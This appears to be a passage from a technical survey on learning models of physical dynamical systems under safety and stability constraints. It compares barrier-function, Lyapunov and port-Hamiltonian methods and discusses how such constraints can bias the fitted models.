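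Xiao and colleagues change the network's weights instead of its output. If the last layer is linear, the velocity is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the barrier condition is linear in those weights too. They then look for weights that satisfy the condition at the current state. If all the last layer's weights may change, the smallest change that satisfies the condition produces the same velocity as the projection formula. If only some may change, they must be able to alter every component of the velocity, or the guarantee can fail.

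The condition is nonlinear in weights deeper in the network, so Xiao and colleagues let the weights vary over time, driven by an artificial control input. They then differentiate h twice to get a condition that is linear in that input.

One of their demonstrations uses a network trained on a spiral, with an obstacle placed on the spiral's path. The corrected trajectory goes around the obstacle and then continues along the spiral. This is the right behaviour for a vehicle that follows the network's output, but the detour would be a wrong prediction of the process that drew the spiral. More recent work such as *Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability* (2026) is also about motion planning.

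### Safety as prior knowledge

A barrier condition in a predictive model is justified if the engineer already knows that the real system never leaves the set. *Learning Dynamical Systems with Side Information* (2020), by Ahmadi and El Khadir, treats the invariance of a set as one of several kinds of prior knowledge and fits polynomial vector fields that satisfy it.

Polynomials allow an exact test of the boundary condition. For the disc, it is enough to find a sum of squares s and any polynomial q such that

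∇h·p = s + qh.

On the boundary, h = 0, so ∇h·p = s, which is never negative. A semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem, can search for p, s and q together. Away from the boundary, q is free, so this test constrains the interior much less than a fixed γ does.

Ahmadi and El Khadir also prove that if the unknown field f* satisfies the side information, then with enough data, a finite sequence of semidefinite programs finds a polynomial field that is as close to f* as desired on a bounded set and over a fixed time. This polynomial field satisfies the same side information up to any chosen tolerance δ. Imposing correct side information therefore need not make the model less accurate, if the polynomial's degree is high enough.

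The tolerance δ matters for safety because if the field only satisfies ∇h·p ≥ −δ on the disc's boundary, trajectories can still leave the disc at a speed of δ/2. Whether the side information is true matters more, because if it is false, the theorem does not guarantee that the learned field is close to f*.

### Fixed and learned safe sets

In the methods so far, the user chooses the safe set. Such a set has a meaning outside the model, such as "below 80 degrees", but it may not be invariant under the real system. For example, a specification for the earlier cubic system, dx/dt = −x + x³, might permit |x| ≤ 1.2. At x = 1.2 the real velocity is +0.528, which carries the state out of the set, so no model that keeps the set invariant can fit the data there.

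An alternative is to learn the set together with the model. Let h = r² − x², with r trainable. For any r up to 1, the set |x| ≤ r is invariant under the true cubic system, and the model can fit that system perfectly inside the set. Training can therefore find the true limit when the specified one is wrong. But r = 0.1 fits just as well as r = 1, so prediction error alone gives no reason to choose the larger set. The set can even shrink to the equilibrium itself, which is invariant but useless as an operating region.

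Training can also move the set away from the states where the machine operates. For example, a machine that follows dx/dt = x − x³ settles at 1 or −1. If an engineer operates it near 1, a valid proof about a small interval around −1 doesn't help them. Training therefore needs a term that rewards a large set, and a requirement that the set contain the intended operating states and exclude the forbidden ones. Goertzen and colleagues had the opposite problem, a set that was too large, so they penalised its volume.

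Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, maximise the volume of the learned set and do not use a learned dynamics model at all. They divide the state space into simplices (triangles, in two dimensions) whose corners are sampled states, and record where the real system goes in one step from each corner. Their barrier function W is linear on each simplex and at most zero on the safe set. At each corner x, with next state x⁺, they require

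W(x⁺) − γᵢW(x) + bLcᵢ < 0.

Here γᵢ is a non-negative number chosen for each simplex, b bounds the slope of W, and cᵢ is the diameter of the simplex. L is the real system's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. The last term is a safety margin that covers the states between the corners. With b = 1, L = 2 and cᵢ = 0.1, it equals 0.2.

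The resulting proof applies to the real system if the measurements are exact and the value of L is not too low. Strong and colleagues consider the second assumption reasonable because L can be estimated from data, but an underestimate invalidates the guarantee. Halving the diameters of the simplices takes about four times as many samples in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in twelve. The demonstrations use two-dimensional systems.

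### Energy levels as safe sets

Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2026), in *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks*, obtain safe sets from a learned energy H, and reach twelve dimensions. Their model has the port-Hamiltonian form with an input u added:

dz/dt = (J − R)∇H + Gu

G determines how the input acts on the state z, and it adds a second term to the energy balance:

dH/dt = −∇HᵀR∇H + ∇HᵀGu.

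The first term is still the energy that friction removes, and the second is the energy that the input supplies. H is half the squared length of z, minus the output of a network that grows at most linearly. The quadratic part dominates far from the origin, so every set {H ≤ c} is bounded, but H can have several minima near the origin.

Around a minimum z*, the barrier function is h = ε − (H(z) − H(z*)), and the safe set is the connected region around z* where h ≥ 0. The state stays inside if, everywhere on the boundary, friction removes at least as much energy as the input can supply. This holds for every input no larger than

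ρ = min over the boundary of ∇HᵀR∇H / ‖Gᵀ∇H‖,

which Betteti and colleagues call the robustness radius. For example, if H = ½‖z‖², R and G are identity matrices and ε = ½, the boundary is the unit sphere, both numerator and denominator equal 1, and ρ = 1.

A larger set does not always have a smaller radius. For a double-well energy, the radius falls to zero as the boundary approaches the saddle between the wells, where ∇H is zero and the barrier condition does not distinguish inward from outward motion. The radius rises again once the set contains both wells.

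Betteti and colleagues compared the model with the best published results and with portHNN-u, an earlier port-Hamiltonian network. Error units differ between rows.

| Benchmark | Published error | portHNN-u error | New model's error | portHNN-u radius | New model's radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silverbox (electronic circuit) | 0.293 | 47.821 | 0.422 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Coupled electric drives | 0.054 | 0.217 | 0.064 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
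| Duffing oscillator | – | 0.254 | 0.048 | 0.0005 | 0.4 |
| Three-link pendulum | 0.051 | 0.276 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| Nano-drone, 0.5 s | 13.712 | – | 12.521 | – | 0.06 |
| Nano-drone, 5 s | 1363.701 | – | 369.025 | – | 0.06 |

An appendix gives different baseline errors for the pendulum, 0.162 and 0.051, but the new model's error is still the lowest. The new model is 44% worse than the best published model on the circuit and 19% worse on the drives. The drone result is the most impressive because the error over 5 seconds is about a quarter of the black-box model's, even though the state has 12 variables and the training runs lasted only 0.5 seconds. On a flight pattern absent from training, the black-box model was more accurate for the first half second, but its error then grew rapidly while the new model's stayed bounded. The black-box network had fewer than half as many parameters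 as the new model, so the energy structure may not account for the whole difference.

Betteti and colleagues scale the inputs so that each channel has a root-mean-square size of about 1 in the validation data. A certified radius of 0.4 therefore covers inputs up to 40% of the typical size. The drone has four inputs, whose combined typical size is 2, so its radius of 0.06 covers only 3% of that. None of the certificates covers inputs as large as those in the validation data. The drone model's trajectory did stay inside its set for 5 seconds, but the certified radius is too small to account for this.

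The radii in the table are also estimates. The search follows random directions outward from each minimum to the boundary and takes the smallest ratio it finds, so it can miss the weakest point. Betteti and colleagues call the tabulated figure an empirical measure for comparing models, and reserve the word "exact" for the minimum over the whole boundary. They set the energy level after training, at the value that 99% of the states in a validation run stay below. This stops the set from shrinking to a point, but the set then describes where the model usually goes, so whether the model's outputs are acceptable to the user needs a separate check.

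The Duffing oscillator shows how a certified margin can differ from the physical one. The equations that generated the data are dq/dt = p and dp/dt = q − q³ − 0.4p + u. With the oscillator's mechanical energy as H, friction removes 0.4p² and the input supplies pu, so the ratio at each state is 0.4|p|. This ratio tends to zero at the turning points, where p = 0, so the radius is zero. The learned model's radius of 0.4 must come either from a learned energy that differs from the mechanical one, which could be a valid certificate for the real oscillator, or from friction that the real oscillator lacks. Evaluating the learned energy along the true equations, which are known here, would show which explanation is correct.

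Betteti and colleagues say their certificates apply to "the *learned model dynamics*, not automatically to the unknown physical plant". Extending the certificates to the real system requires a proven bound on the mismatch between model and system at every boundary state, for every permitted input. One then subtracts the energy that the worst mismatch could add from the energy that friction removes. In the unit-sphere example, a mismatch of at most 0.3 reduces the radius from 1 to 0.7, and a mismatch above 1 leaves no guarantee.

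Such a bound is hard even to define for three of the benchmarks: the circuit, the drives and the pendulum. In these models, z is an internal state that the network constructs from the measured outputs, so there is no measured dz/dt to compare with the model's. The Duffing and drone models use the physical state, so the comparison is possible.

### Proving safety after training

The alternative is to train the dynamics without a safety condition and attempt the proof afterwards. Training then doesn't remove an outward velocity of 0.3 at the boundary, so a correct proof method cannot certify the disc. Such proofs take a lot of computation for large networks, as Lyapunov proofs do, and two recent papers present methods meant to reduce it.

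In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) train only the barrier function and keep the dynamics, the set of initial states and the set of unsafe states fixed. This function, B, has the opposite sign to h. It must be positive on the unsafe states, at most zero on the initial states, and decreasing along the dynamics wherever it is zero.

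Kranzlmüller and colleagues check these conditions over whole sets of states, rather than at sample points as ordinary training would. They pass each set through the network and compute bounds that contain every possible output. They locate the surface B = 0 by repeatedly splitting the state space and discarding the pieces that provably do not contain it. The loss penalises the worst value within the bounds, so a loss of zero proves all three conditions at every state. They report that the method scales well with dimension.

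For the drifting system, with initial states near the centre and everything outside the disc unsafe, no valid B exists, so the loss can never reach zero. But a loss that stays positive does not prove that a model is unsafe, because the barrier network may be too small or the bounds too loose. Simulating the model from the initial states can sometimes resolve the question, since a single trajectory that reaches an unsafe state proves the model unsafe.

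*Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2025) starts with two trained networks, a model f that predicts the next state and a candidate barrier function B that is at most zero on its intended safe set. To find where the candidate works, the algorithm first uses existing software that bounds a network's outputs to find a region where B(f(x)) ≤ γB(x) provably holds. It then looks inside that region for a complete connected piece of {B ≤ 0}.

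Because the model moves in steps, if {B ≤ 0} consists of two separate regions and only one lies within the user's limits, a single step could jump from that region to the other without B becoming positive. The algorithm therefore also verifies that B is positive at every point outside the permitted region that the model could reach from it in one step.

Any set the algorithm returns is invariant for the model, but the algorithm may return none even when one exists. If it certifies one island and fails on another, the engineer knows which states to examine and can compare the model's velocities there with the recorded ones or collect more data. A projected model would have passed on both islands regardless of the data.

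## Learning the model, the controller and the proof together

Most machines have inputs, such as motor torques or valve settings, and engineers usually want a model so that they can choose those inputs well. The model then gives a velocity f(x, u) for each state x and input u. A controller π computes the input from the state. Many machines are unstable when left alone, so V only has to decrease while the controller is acting:

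∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≤ −αV(x).

If some input makes V decrease at every state except the equilibrium, control theorists call V a control Lyapunov function.

For example, the system dx/dt = x + 0.5u moves away from zero if u = 0. The controller u = −3x turns it into dx/dt = −0.5x, and V = x² then satisfies the inequality with α = 1. An engineer who doesn't know the equation has to learn the model, V and π from data, and can train all three with one loss. If the controller is too weak to satisfy the inequality, training can strengthen the controller, or it can change the model so that the system looks easier to control.

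### One correction for every input

*Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability*, published by Min, Richards and Azizan in 2023, extends the projection to systems with inputs. Requiring V to decrease for every input would be wrong, since a motor can always push a machine away from its equilibrium. The method therefore imposes the condition only at the input that the controller would choose. It trains a nominal network f̂(x, u), a controller network π(x) and a Lyapunov network V(x). For a recorded state x and input u, the model runs these steps:

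1. Compute π(x), V(x) and ∇V(x).
2. Compute f̂(x, π(x)), the nominal velocity if the controller had chosen the input.
3. Compute the violation at that input, ∇V·f̂(x, π(x)) + αV.
4. If the violation is positive, find the smallest change in velocity that removes it, and add this change to f̂(x, u), the nominal velocity for the recorded input.

As a formula,

f(x, u) = f̂(x, u) − ∇V · ReLU(∇V·f̂(x, π(x)) + αV) / ‖∇V‖².

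The correction depends on the state but not on the input u, so it shifts the velocity by the same amount for every input. The nominal network alone determines the modelled effect of changing the input.

Suppose the nominal network has learned the true dynamics, dx/dt = x + 0.5u, exactly, but the controller outputs only −2 at x = 1. The nominal velocity under the controller is 0. With V = x² and α = 1, the violation is 1 and the correction subtracts 0.5 from the velocity, so the model at x = 1 becomes f(1, u) = 0.5 + 0.5u. Its velocity under the controller is −0.5, as the proof requires. The real velocity is still 0, and the model is now wrong by 0.5 for every input recorded at that state.

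This error trains the controller. Moving π(1) from −2 toward −3 reduces the violation, and at −3 the correction vanishes and the model fits the data again. So with plenty of data on the effect of inputs, a model that fits well tends to come with a working controller. Once the correction is zero at every record, the loss does little to improve the controller further, because it doesn't reward fast convergence or low effort. Min and colleagues leave controller performance to future work.

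The loss is the squared error in velocity, multiplied by a weight 1 + exp(−β‖u − π(x)‖²). A record whose input matches the controller's counts up to twice as much as one with a very different input, which makes the model more accurate for inputs the controller would choose. A tanh function keeps the controller's output within the motor's limits. The method makes the origin an equilibrium by subtracting the nominal network's output at (0, π(0)), so the controller can apply a nonzero input there.

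Min and colleagues' choice of V weakens the guarantee. They replace Manek and Kolter's input-convex network with an ordinary one, because a useful V need not be convex. An ordinary network can have extra critical points, where ∇V is zero, so they also replace the denominator ‖∇V‖² with 0.001 wherever it would be smaller. At those states the correction is too small to remove the whole violation. They argue that the exact projection is recovered after training because the Lyapunov inequality implies a nonzero gradient, but they assume the inequality, which the smaller correction may fail to enforce. With their settings, the correction is too small within about 0.03 of the origin wherever V reduces to its quadratic term.

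### Running the learned controller on the true simulator

Min and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems with two state variables each. For each system they drew 100,000 states and inputs uniformly from a box and recorded the velocities.

- **Van der Pol oscillator, μ = 1.** The input acts on the acceleration. Min and colleagues describe the origin as already stable without control, but it is unstable for this μ, so the controller had a real task.
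- **Inverted pendulum.** The controller applies a torque of at most 5 to hold the pendulum upright. Gravity's largest torque is 0.74, so the motor is almost seven times as strong as it needs to be.
- **Bicycle.** It travels at constant speed and has to follow a circle. The steering angle enters the equations through its tangent, so a model that is linear in the input would not fit.

Min and colleagues then ran each learned controller on the true equations. All three systems reached the desired state in the plotted trajectories, which started from a handful of random states. For the pendulum, the distance from the target shrank quite differently in the model and in the simulator. They attribute this to model errors near zero angular velocity, where the real pendulum moves more slowly than the model predicts. They suggest building into the model the fact that angular velocity is the derivative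 of the angle.

The experiments didn't compare joint training with any other method, so they don't show whether it works better than fitting a model first and designing a controller afterwards. The data were also unusually good, because uniform sampling covers every combination of state and input in the box, including strong torques at states far from upright. Such data would be hard to collect from a real unstable machine.

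Min and colleagues also prove a theorem about the real system. The real state reaches a ball of radius r around the origin if

(L + L*)δ + e < αεr²/M.

L and L* are the Lipschitz constants of the model and the real system, e is the largest model error at a recorded point, and M is the steepest slope of V outside the ball. The constant ε is the coefficient of V's quadratic term, and δ is the largest distance from any pair (x, π(x)) to the nearest recorded point.

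The inequality is far too strict to explain the pendulum result. The typical distance between neighbouring records is about 0.1, and one unit of torque changes the pendulum's angular acceleration by 26.7, so the left side is at least 2.7. The right side is only 0.44 for a ball of radius 1, with V = 0.5‖x‖² and α = 5, the larger of the two α values used.

### If the effect of the input is known

*Learning Stabilizable Deep Dynamics Models*, published by Kashima, Yoshiuchi and Kawano in 2022, makes a stronger assumption. The system has the form

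dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where the engineer already knows g, the effect of the input, and has to learn only f, the drift. For some machines this is realistic. A drone's designer may know the thrust of its motors and its mass accurately but not the forces of the surrounding air.

The projection now changes the drift:

f(x) = f̂(x) − ∇V · ReLU(∇V·(f̂(x) + g(x)π(x)) + W(x)) / ‖∇V‖².

W can be any function that is positive away from the origin. Setting W = αV gives exponential stability, and other choices limit the effect of disturbances. V has Manek and Kolter's input-convex form. Because g is known, recordings with u = 0 are enough for training.

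Kashima and colleagues tested the method on a van der Pol oscillator, using 10,000 states on a grid. The learned drift had a stable limit cycle, like the real one, even though the model provably converges to the origin under its controller. Requiring that a controller can stabilise the model therefore did not prevent the model from learning the real system's instability. The learned controller also stabilised the true equations.

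They prove that it must do so from every state in a set {V ≤ c} if the error in the drift is smaller than W divided by an upper bound on ‖∇V‖ everywhere in that set except the origin. In the first run, this condition failed at 13 of the 10,000 grid points, although the controller worked. Requiring V to decrease faster in the model allows a larger error in the drift, so they doubled W, from 500‖x‖² to 1,000‖x‖², and reduced the quadratic term in V. The condition then held at the points they checked, but the controller's output became much larger, which they attribute to the theorem's conservatism.

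### A machine that is easier to control in the model

The known g protects Kashima and colleagues' method from the main danger of joint training. Take the system dx/dt = x + 0.5u again, but suppose the model has learned an input gain of 1 instead of 0.5. In the model, u = −1.5x is enough to give dx/dt = −0.5x, and V = x² proves stability with α = 1. In the real system, the same controller gives

dx/dt = x − 0.75x = 0.25x,

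which is unstable. After 9.2 time units, the model predicts that the state has shrunk to a hundredth of its starting value, but the real state has grown tenfold. No verifier would find a fault in the proof, because the modelled system really is stable.

Overestimating the gain makes the controller too weak. If the controller is always just strong enough to achieve α = 1 in the model, the real system is unstable when the estimated gain exceeds 0.75. How often that happens depends on the recorded inputs. With 100 records, noise of standard deviation 0.25 in the velocity, a known drift and inputs of ±0.1, the standard error of the gain is 0.25, so the estimate exceeds 0.75 about 16% of the time. In another 2% of cases the estimate is negative, and the controller pushes in the wrong direction. With inputs of ±1, the standard error falls to 0.025 and both failures practically disappear.

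Requiring α = 4 also helps, because the controller then works for any positive estimate up to 1.5. But the controller has to be twice as strong when the estimate is correct, and it still fails if the estimate has the wrong sign.

These errors come from noise and would affect any method that estimates the gain. Joint training can add a systematic error in the same direction. Suppose the input is limited to between −1 and 1. At x = 0.8 the real velocity is at least 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so no controller can bring the state back. The model must still return to zero from there, and with V = x² and α = 1 its velocity under the controller must be −0.4 or less, which is at least 0.7 below the real velocity.

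If the recorded inputs at x = 0.8 are all ±0.1, lowering the drift by 0.7 causes an error of 0.7 in every record. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 1.2 gives the same velocity at u = −1 but causes an error of only 0.07, because the recorded inputs are small. A least-squares fit therefore raises the gain, which makes the modelled motor stronger. If the recorded inputs had covered the range from −1 to 1 evenly, the best mixture of the two changes would leave a root-mean-square error of 0.35, which an engineer would be much more likely to notice.

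A network that is nonlinear in u, such as Min and colleagues' f̂, can avoid even the 0.07 error by fitting the data between u = −0.1 and u = 0.1 and bending outside that range. The training loss is then zero, but the model includes a controller and a proof for a state from which the real machine cannot recover. If g is fixed at 0.5, as in Kashima and colleagues' method, only the drift can change, and the 0.7 error remains visible.

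Recordings from a machine that already has a controller cause a different problem. Suppose all the data come from the real system under u = −3x. Every record satisfies dx/dt = −0.5x, so any model dx/dt = ax + bu with a − 3b = −0.5 fits perfectly. In one such model, a = −0.5 and b = 0, so the machine is stable by itself and the controller π = 0 has a valid proof. On the real system, π = 0 would make the state grow like eᵗ.

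More data of the same kind would not help, because the input never varies independently of the state. Sivaranjani and colleagues describe persistent excitation, the standard requirement for linear systems. A matrix whose columns are overlapping stretches of the recorded input must have linearly independent rows. Under u = −3x, each sampled input is a fixed fraction of the one before, so the matrix has rank one. Adding a small random signal to the existing controller's output would make the gain identifiable while keeping the machine under control.

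### When the constraint improves control

Limited data can also be a reason to impose the condition, if the real system satisfies it. *Learning Stabilizable Nonlinear Dynamics with Contraction-Based Regularization* (Singh, Richards and colleagues, 2019) required a model to be stabilisable along every trajectory it can produce. The certificate is a control contraction metric, a measure of the distance between neighbouring trajectories, chosen so that some controller can always shrink that distance. In directions that the input cannot affect, the trajectories have to approach each other on their own. If the model is correct, a robot can then follow any path planned with it.

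Singh and colleagues fitted the drift, the effect of the input and the metric by alternating between two convex optimisation problems. They imposed the condition only at sampled states, as regularisation, and warned that a hard constraint could have "adverse bias effects" on the model if the real system isn't stabilisable everywhere.

They tested it on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane, with six state variables and two motor thrusts. They compared three models with the same features and noiseless data: one with almost no regularisation, one with a ridge penalty (which discourages large coefficients), and one with the stabilisability condition. For each model, they planned 120 flights to a hovering point and ran them on the true simulator, using a standard linear feedback controller computed from that model to keep the drone on the planned path.

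With 100 training samples, the first two models produced many flights that went unstable, but the drone followed every path planned with the stabilisable model with bounded error. The ridge model still had unstable flights at 250 samples and no longer had them at 500. The stabilisable model kept the lowest tracking errors up to 1,000 samples, but its advantage was much smaller by then. The errors in predicted velocity on 2,000 unseen samples rank the models differently:

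| Training samples | Almost no regularisation | Ridge penalty | Stabilisability condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.072 | 0.380 | 0.342 |
| 250 | 0.088 | 0.243 | 0.223 |
| 500 | 0.047 | 0.172 | 0.178 |
| 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.146 | 0.138 |

The model with the best predictions was bad for planning. Its error was between a fifth and two fifths of the stabilisable model's, but some of its flights were unstable even with 1,000 samples. The ridge model predicted about as well as the stabilisable model, but its flights were much worse on small datasets. Sivaranjani and colleagues argue that a correct constraint is likely to improve generalisation even if it makes the model somewhat less accurate on the training data. In this experiment, the constraint did not improve one-step prediction over the least regularised model, and it helped only when a controller used the constrained model.

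The result also held on a real quadrotor. Singh and colleagues trained the models on 150 noisy samples from flights in circles and swoops, then had the drone fly a figure eight. With the ridge model, it lost control and crashed about 1.5 metres from where it should have been. With the stabilisable model, it grazed the ground once but kept its error bounded. The stabilisable model's validation error rose during training from about 4.56, close to the ridge model's, to 4.73, so choosing by validation error would have meant choosing the model that crashed.

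Several features of the experiment made this success more likely. The simulated drone was known to be stabilisable in the required sense, so the condition was true. In the simulation, Singh and colleagues also built in the fact that the motors' effect is the same at every state, which left the model little room to exaggerate that effect. They kept the ridge penalty fixed, and tuning it for flight performance might have narrowed the gap. The certificate gave no guarantee in flight, because the feedback controller didn't use it and the condition still failed at up to 1% of validation states in simulation. The experiment is good evidence that a true constraint can produce a more useful model from little data, but it provides little evidence about the proof.

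A constraint that holds for the real system doesn't settle the gain problem either. With no limit on u, the system dx/dt = x + 0.5u is stabilisable, and so is the false model with a gain of 1. Requiring stabilisability excludes models that no controller could stabilise, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining models is correct.

### Fitting the model from data alone

Alternatively, a safe reinforcement learning program can fit the model to the data alone, then use that model to train a controller, called a policy, and a barrier function, which serves as the certificate. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2021) takes this approach and aims for no safety violations during training.

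With this separation, difficulty in finding a certificate cannot change the model of the machine. In the example with limited input, a model fitted to enough varied data would have a gain close to 0.5. The search for a controller at x = 0.8 would then correctly fail, though in general a failed search does not prove that no controller exists.

Separation doesn't remove the errors caused by noise. A controller trained on a model with a gain of 1 is too weak, however the model got that gain. A policy trained for high reward may even steer the system towards states where the model's errors raise the predicted reward. Reinforcement learning can correct such errors by collecting new data in the states the policy visits, but a program that must never violate a safety limit needs a sufficiently accurate model before it visits them.

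More recent work mostly keeps the steps separate or assumes the equations are known. *L-Learning* (2026) learns a robot's energy function from stored interaction data, derives the equations of motion from it, and then constructs a Lyapunov function and a tracking controller. Because the Lyapunov function is constructed after the model is learned, it does not restrict the model as the laws of mechanics do. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) lists several methods that train a policy and a Lyapunov function together and then verify them formally. This verification relies on the equations supplied to it, so the controller for the model with the wrong gain would also pass.

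Pauli and Barreau keep the projection but apply it to a system whose equations are known. Their controller is a linear feedback plus a term that acts when the linear part does not make V fall fast enough. The training loss is the squared size of the change the projection makes to the controlled system. Since the system's equations are fixed, training can reduce the loss only by improving the controller or V, or by lowering the rate at which V must fall.

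Pauli and Barreau applied the method to a van der Pol oscillator and to a system with a destabilising cubic term. A random search over the training region, and over a region 1.4 times as wide, found no state where the learned V violated the conditions for a control Lyapunov function. They say this is not a formal certificate. An engineer with only data would have to fit the equations first, and any error in the estimated gain would carry over to the controller.

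Some controllers hardly depend on the estimated gain. In a port-Hamiltonian model with input matrix G, the feedback u = −kGᵀ∇H removes energy for any positive k. For a pendulum with a motor at its pivot, Gᵀ∇H is proportional to the angular velocity, so the motor brakes the motion. If the engineer has the sign of the motor's effect right, misjudging its strength changes only how hard it brakes. However, Drgoňa and colleagues point out that a port-Hamiltonian network does not by itself stabilise a chosen equilibrium. Braking brings the pendulum to rest hanging down, but holding it upright requires a controller strong enough to overcome gravity.

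## Measuring how much the condition distorts the fit

If a constrained model fits worse than its unconstrained twin, the right repair depends on the cause. At a state x, the Lyapunov condition permits only velocities with ∇V·f ≤ −αV. The distance from the real velocity f* to the nearest permitted one is

d(x) = ReLU(∇V·f* + αV) / ‖∇V‖.

With V and α fixed, no amount of training can bring the model's error at x below d(x). There are four reasons why the condition may change the fit:

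- **The property is false.** Whatever V and positive α the engineer chooses, d is positive somewhere. The cubic system beyond x = 1 is an example.
- **V has the wrong shape.** For this V, d stays positive even as α approaches zero, but another V would remove it. The squared distance did this to the matrix example over a third of the plane.
- **The decay rate is too high.** The system dx/dt = −0.5x satisfies the condition with V = x² for any α up to 1. At α = 1.5 the model must return −0.75x or faster, which is an error of at least 0.25|x|.
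- **The data are noisy.** The real system satisfies the condition and d is zero, but some recorded velocities fall outside the permitted half-space by chance.

More data removes only the effect of noise, and that effect is often beneficial.

### Clipping a single coefficient

The system x_{t+1} = a·x_t has one unknown number, a. Suppose an engineer estimates a from noisy data, and the estimate is normally distributed with mean a and standard deviation s. (This is a simplification, since least-squares estimates from a single record are skewed when a is close to 1.) The state grows without limit if a exceeds 1, so the engineer replaces any estimate above 1 with 1.

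Clipping changes the average estimate even if the real system is stable. With k = (1 − a)/s, and φ and Φ for the density and distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the average moves by

−s[φ(k) − k(1 − Φ(k))].

If a is one s below 1, the engineer clips 16% of the estimates and their average falls by 0.08s. If a = 1, the engineer clips half of them and the average falls by 0.40s. The constrained estimate is therefore biased toward stability, even though the true system satisfies the condition.

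The clipped estimate is also more accurate, because clipping reduces the variance by more than it adds in squared bias. The mean squared error, which is the sum of the two, falls from s² to 0.76s² in the first case and to 0.50s² in the second. This is an example of the bias–variance trade-off. Clipping helps because the true value lies in the permitted range, so moving an estimate from outside the range to the nearest permitted value brings it closer to the true value. The same is true of a velocity estimate when the permitted half-space contains the real velocity.

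A slightly false condition can also improve accuracy. If a is 1 + 0.5s, the system is unstable, but clipping still lowers the mean squared error to 0.66s². Clipping increases the error only if a exceeds 1 by more than about 0.84s. So if a constrained model beats its unconstrained twin on a small dataset, that is weak evidence that the real system is stable. If a exceeds 1, clipping eventually increases the error as more data is added, because s shrinks while a stays the same.

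### Why one-step error hides the distortion

Suppose the real coefficient is 0.99. If the engineer uses V = x² and requires V to fall by 10% per step, the model's coefficient can be at most about 0.95. The two predictions for the next state, 0.99x and 0.95x, differ by only 4%.

Over many steps the difference is large. The time constant, the number of steps in which the state shrinks to 37% of its starting value, is about 100 for the real system and about 20 for the model. After 50 steps, the real state is at 61% of its starting value and the model's is at 8%.

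Random disturbances make the error even harder to see in a one-step test. If each step adds a disturbance with standard deviation 1, the best possible model has a root-mean-square one-step error of 1. The model with coefficient 0.95 has an error of 1.04, and variation between training runs can easily hide that difference. But under a constant push, the real state settles at 100 times the push and the model's at 20 times.

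For oscillating systems, the corresponding quantity is the height of the resonant peak, the strong response to inputs near the system's natural frequency. A linear model of such a system has complex pairs of eigenvalues, or poles. If a pair has magnitude r just below 1, the peak's height is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − r), so lowering r from 0.99 to 0.95 also makes the peak about five times lower.

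### Linear models that came out too stable

People who fit linear models found this bias long before anyone projected a neural network. Subspace identification estimates a sequence of internal states from the recordings, then finds the matrix A in x_{t+1} = Ax_t by least squares. The model is stable if no eigenvalue of A has magnitude above 1.

This estimate is unbiased with unlimited data and the correct number of state variables (Goethals, Van Gestel and colleagues, 2003, *Identification of Positive Real Models in Subspace Identification by Using Regularization*). With finite data, it can be unstable even if the real system is stable. *Identification of Stable Models in Subspace Identification by Using Regularization* (Van Gestel, Suykens and colleagues, 2001) adds a term to the least-squares objective that makes the model stable. But *Specialized Interior Point Algorithm for Stable Nonlinear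 System Identification* (Umenberger and Manchester, 2018) reports that several researchers noticed that guaranteed stability often comes with a bias towards models that are "too stable".

Two methods by Lacy and Bernstein show where such a bias can come from. The first requires the largest singular value of A to be at most 1. This value is the greatest factor by which A can lengthen a vector, so the state can never move farther from the origin. The method therefore fixes V as the squared distance from the origin, as SEDS does. The matrix [[0.3, 10], [0, 0.3]] is stable, with both eigenvalues at 0.3, but the method excludes it because it sends (0, 1) to (10, 0.3).

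Their second method learns a matrix P that defines a quadratic V, and so admits almost every stable matrix. To keep the optimisation convex, it multiplies the one-step errors by P. With a single state variable, the version that Umenberger and Manchester print minimises

p² Σ(x_{t+1} − a·x_t)², subject to p(1 − a²) ≥ μ,

where μ is a fixed positive number. A coefficient close to 1 forces p to be large, and a large p magnifies every error. Choosing the smallest permitted p turns the objective into the ordinary sum of squares divided by (1 − a²)², apart from a constant factor. If the real coefficient is 0.99 and random disturbances drive the system, the minimum is at about 0.71, however long the recording. The time constant drops from 100 steps to 3. (Without noise the answer would be correct, because an error of zero stays zero for any p.) The condition is true here and V has a suitable shape,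 so the whole bias comes from the objective.

Siddiqi, Boots and Gordon describe the choice in similar terms in *A Constraint Generation Approach to Learning Stable Linear Dynamical Systems*. The first method minimises the right error but searches the wrong set of matrices, while the second searches nearly the right set but minimises a distorted error. The set of stable matrices is hard to optimise over because it isn't convex. For example, the matrix above and its transpose are both stable, but their average, [[0.3, 5], [5, 0.3]], has an eigenvalue of 5.3.

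Their own method adds constraints only as they become necessary:

1. Fit A by ordinary least squares. If it is stable, stop.
2. If it is unstable, its largest singular value exceeds 1. Add one linear constraint that excludes this A but no matrix whose singular values are all at most 1.
3. Fit again, and repeat until the eigenvalues show that A is stable. This usually happens before the largest singular value falls to 1.
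4. Search between the last unstable matrix and the stable one for the matrix closest to the least-squares solution that is still stable.

They tested the three methods on short videos of steam and of a fountain, using 80 frames for training. The table gives the increase in squared one-step error over ordinary least squares.

| Video | State variables | Constraint generation | Lacy and Bernstein, first method | Lacy and Bernstein, second method |
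|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 10 | 45.2% | 103.3% | 546.9% |
| Steam | 20 | 58.4% | 154.7% | 294.8% |
| Steam | 40 | 20.2% | 282.7% | 768.5% |
| Fountain | 10 | 0.1% | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| Fountain | 20 | 1.2% | 5.0% | 22.3% |
| Fountain | 40 | 3.3% | 4.8% | 21.5% |

Lacy and Bernstein's first method ran out of memory above 10 state variables, so Siddiqi and colleagues reproduced it for larger models by adding constraints until every singular value was at most 1.

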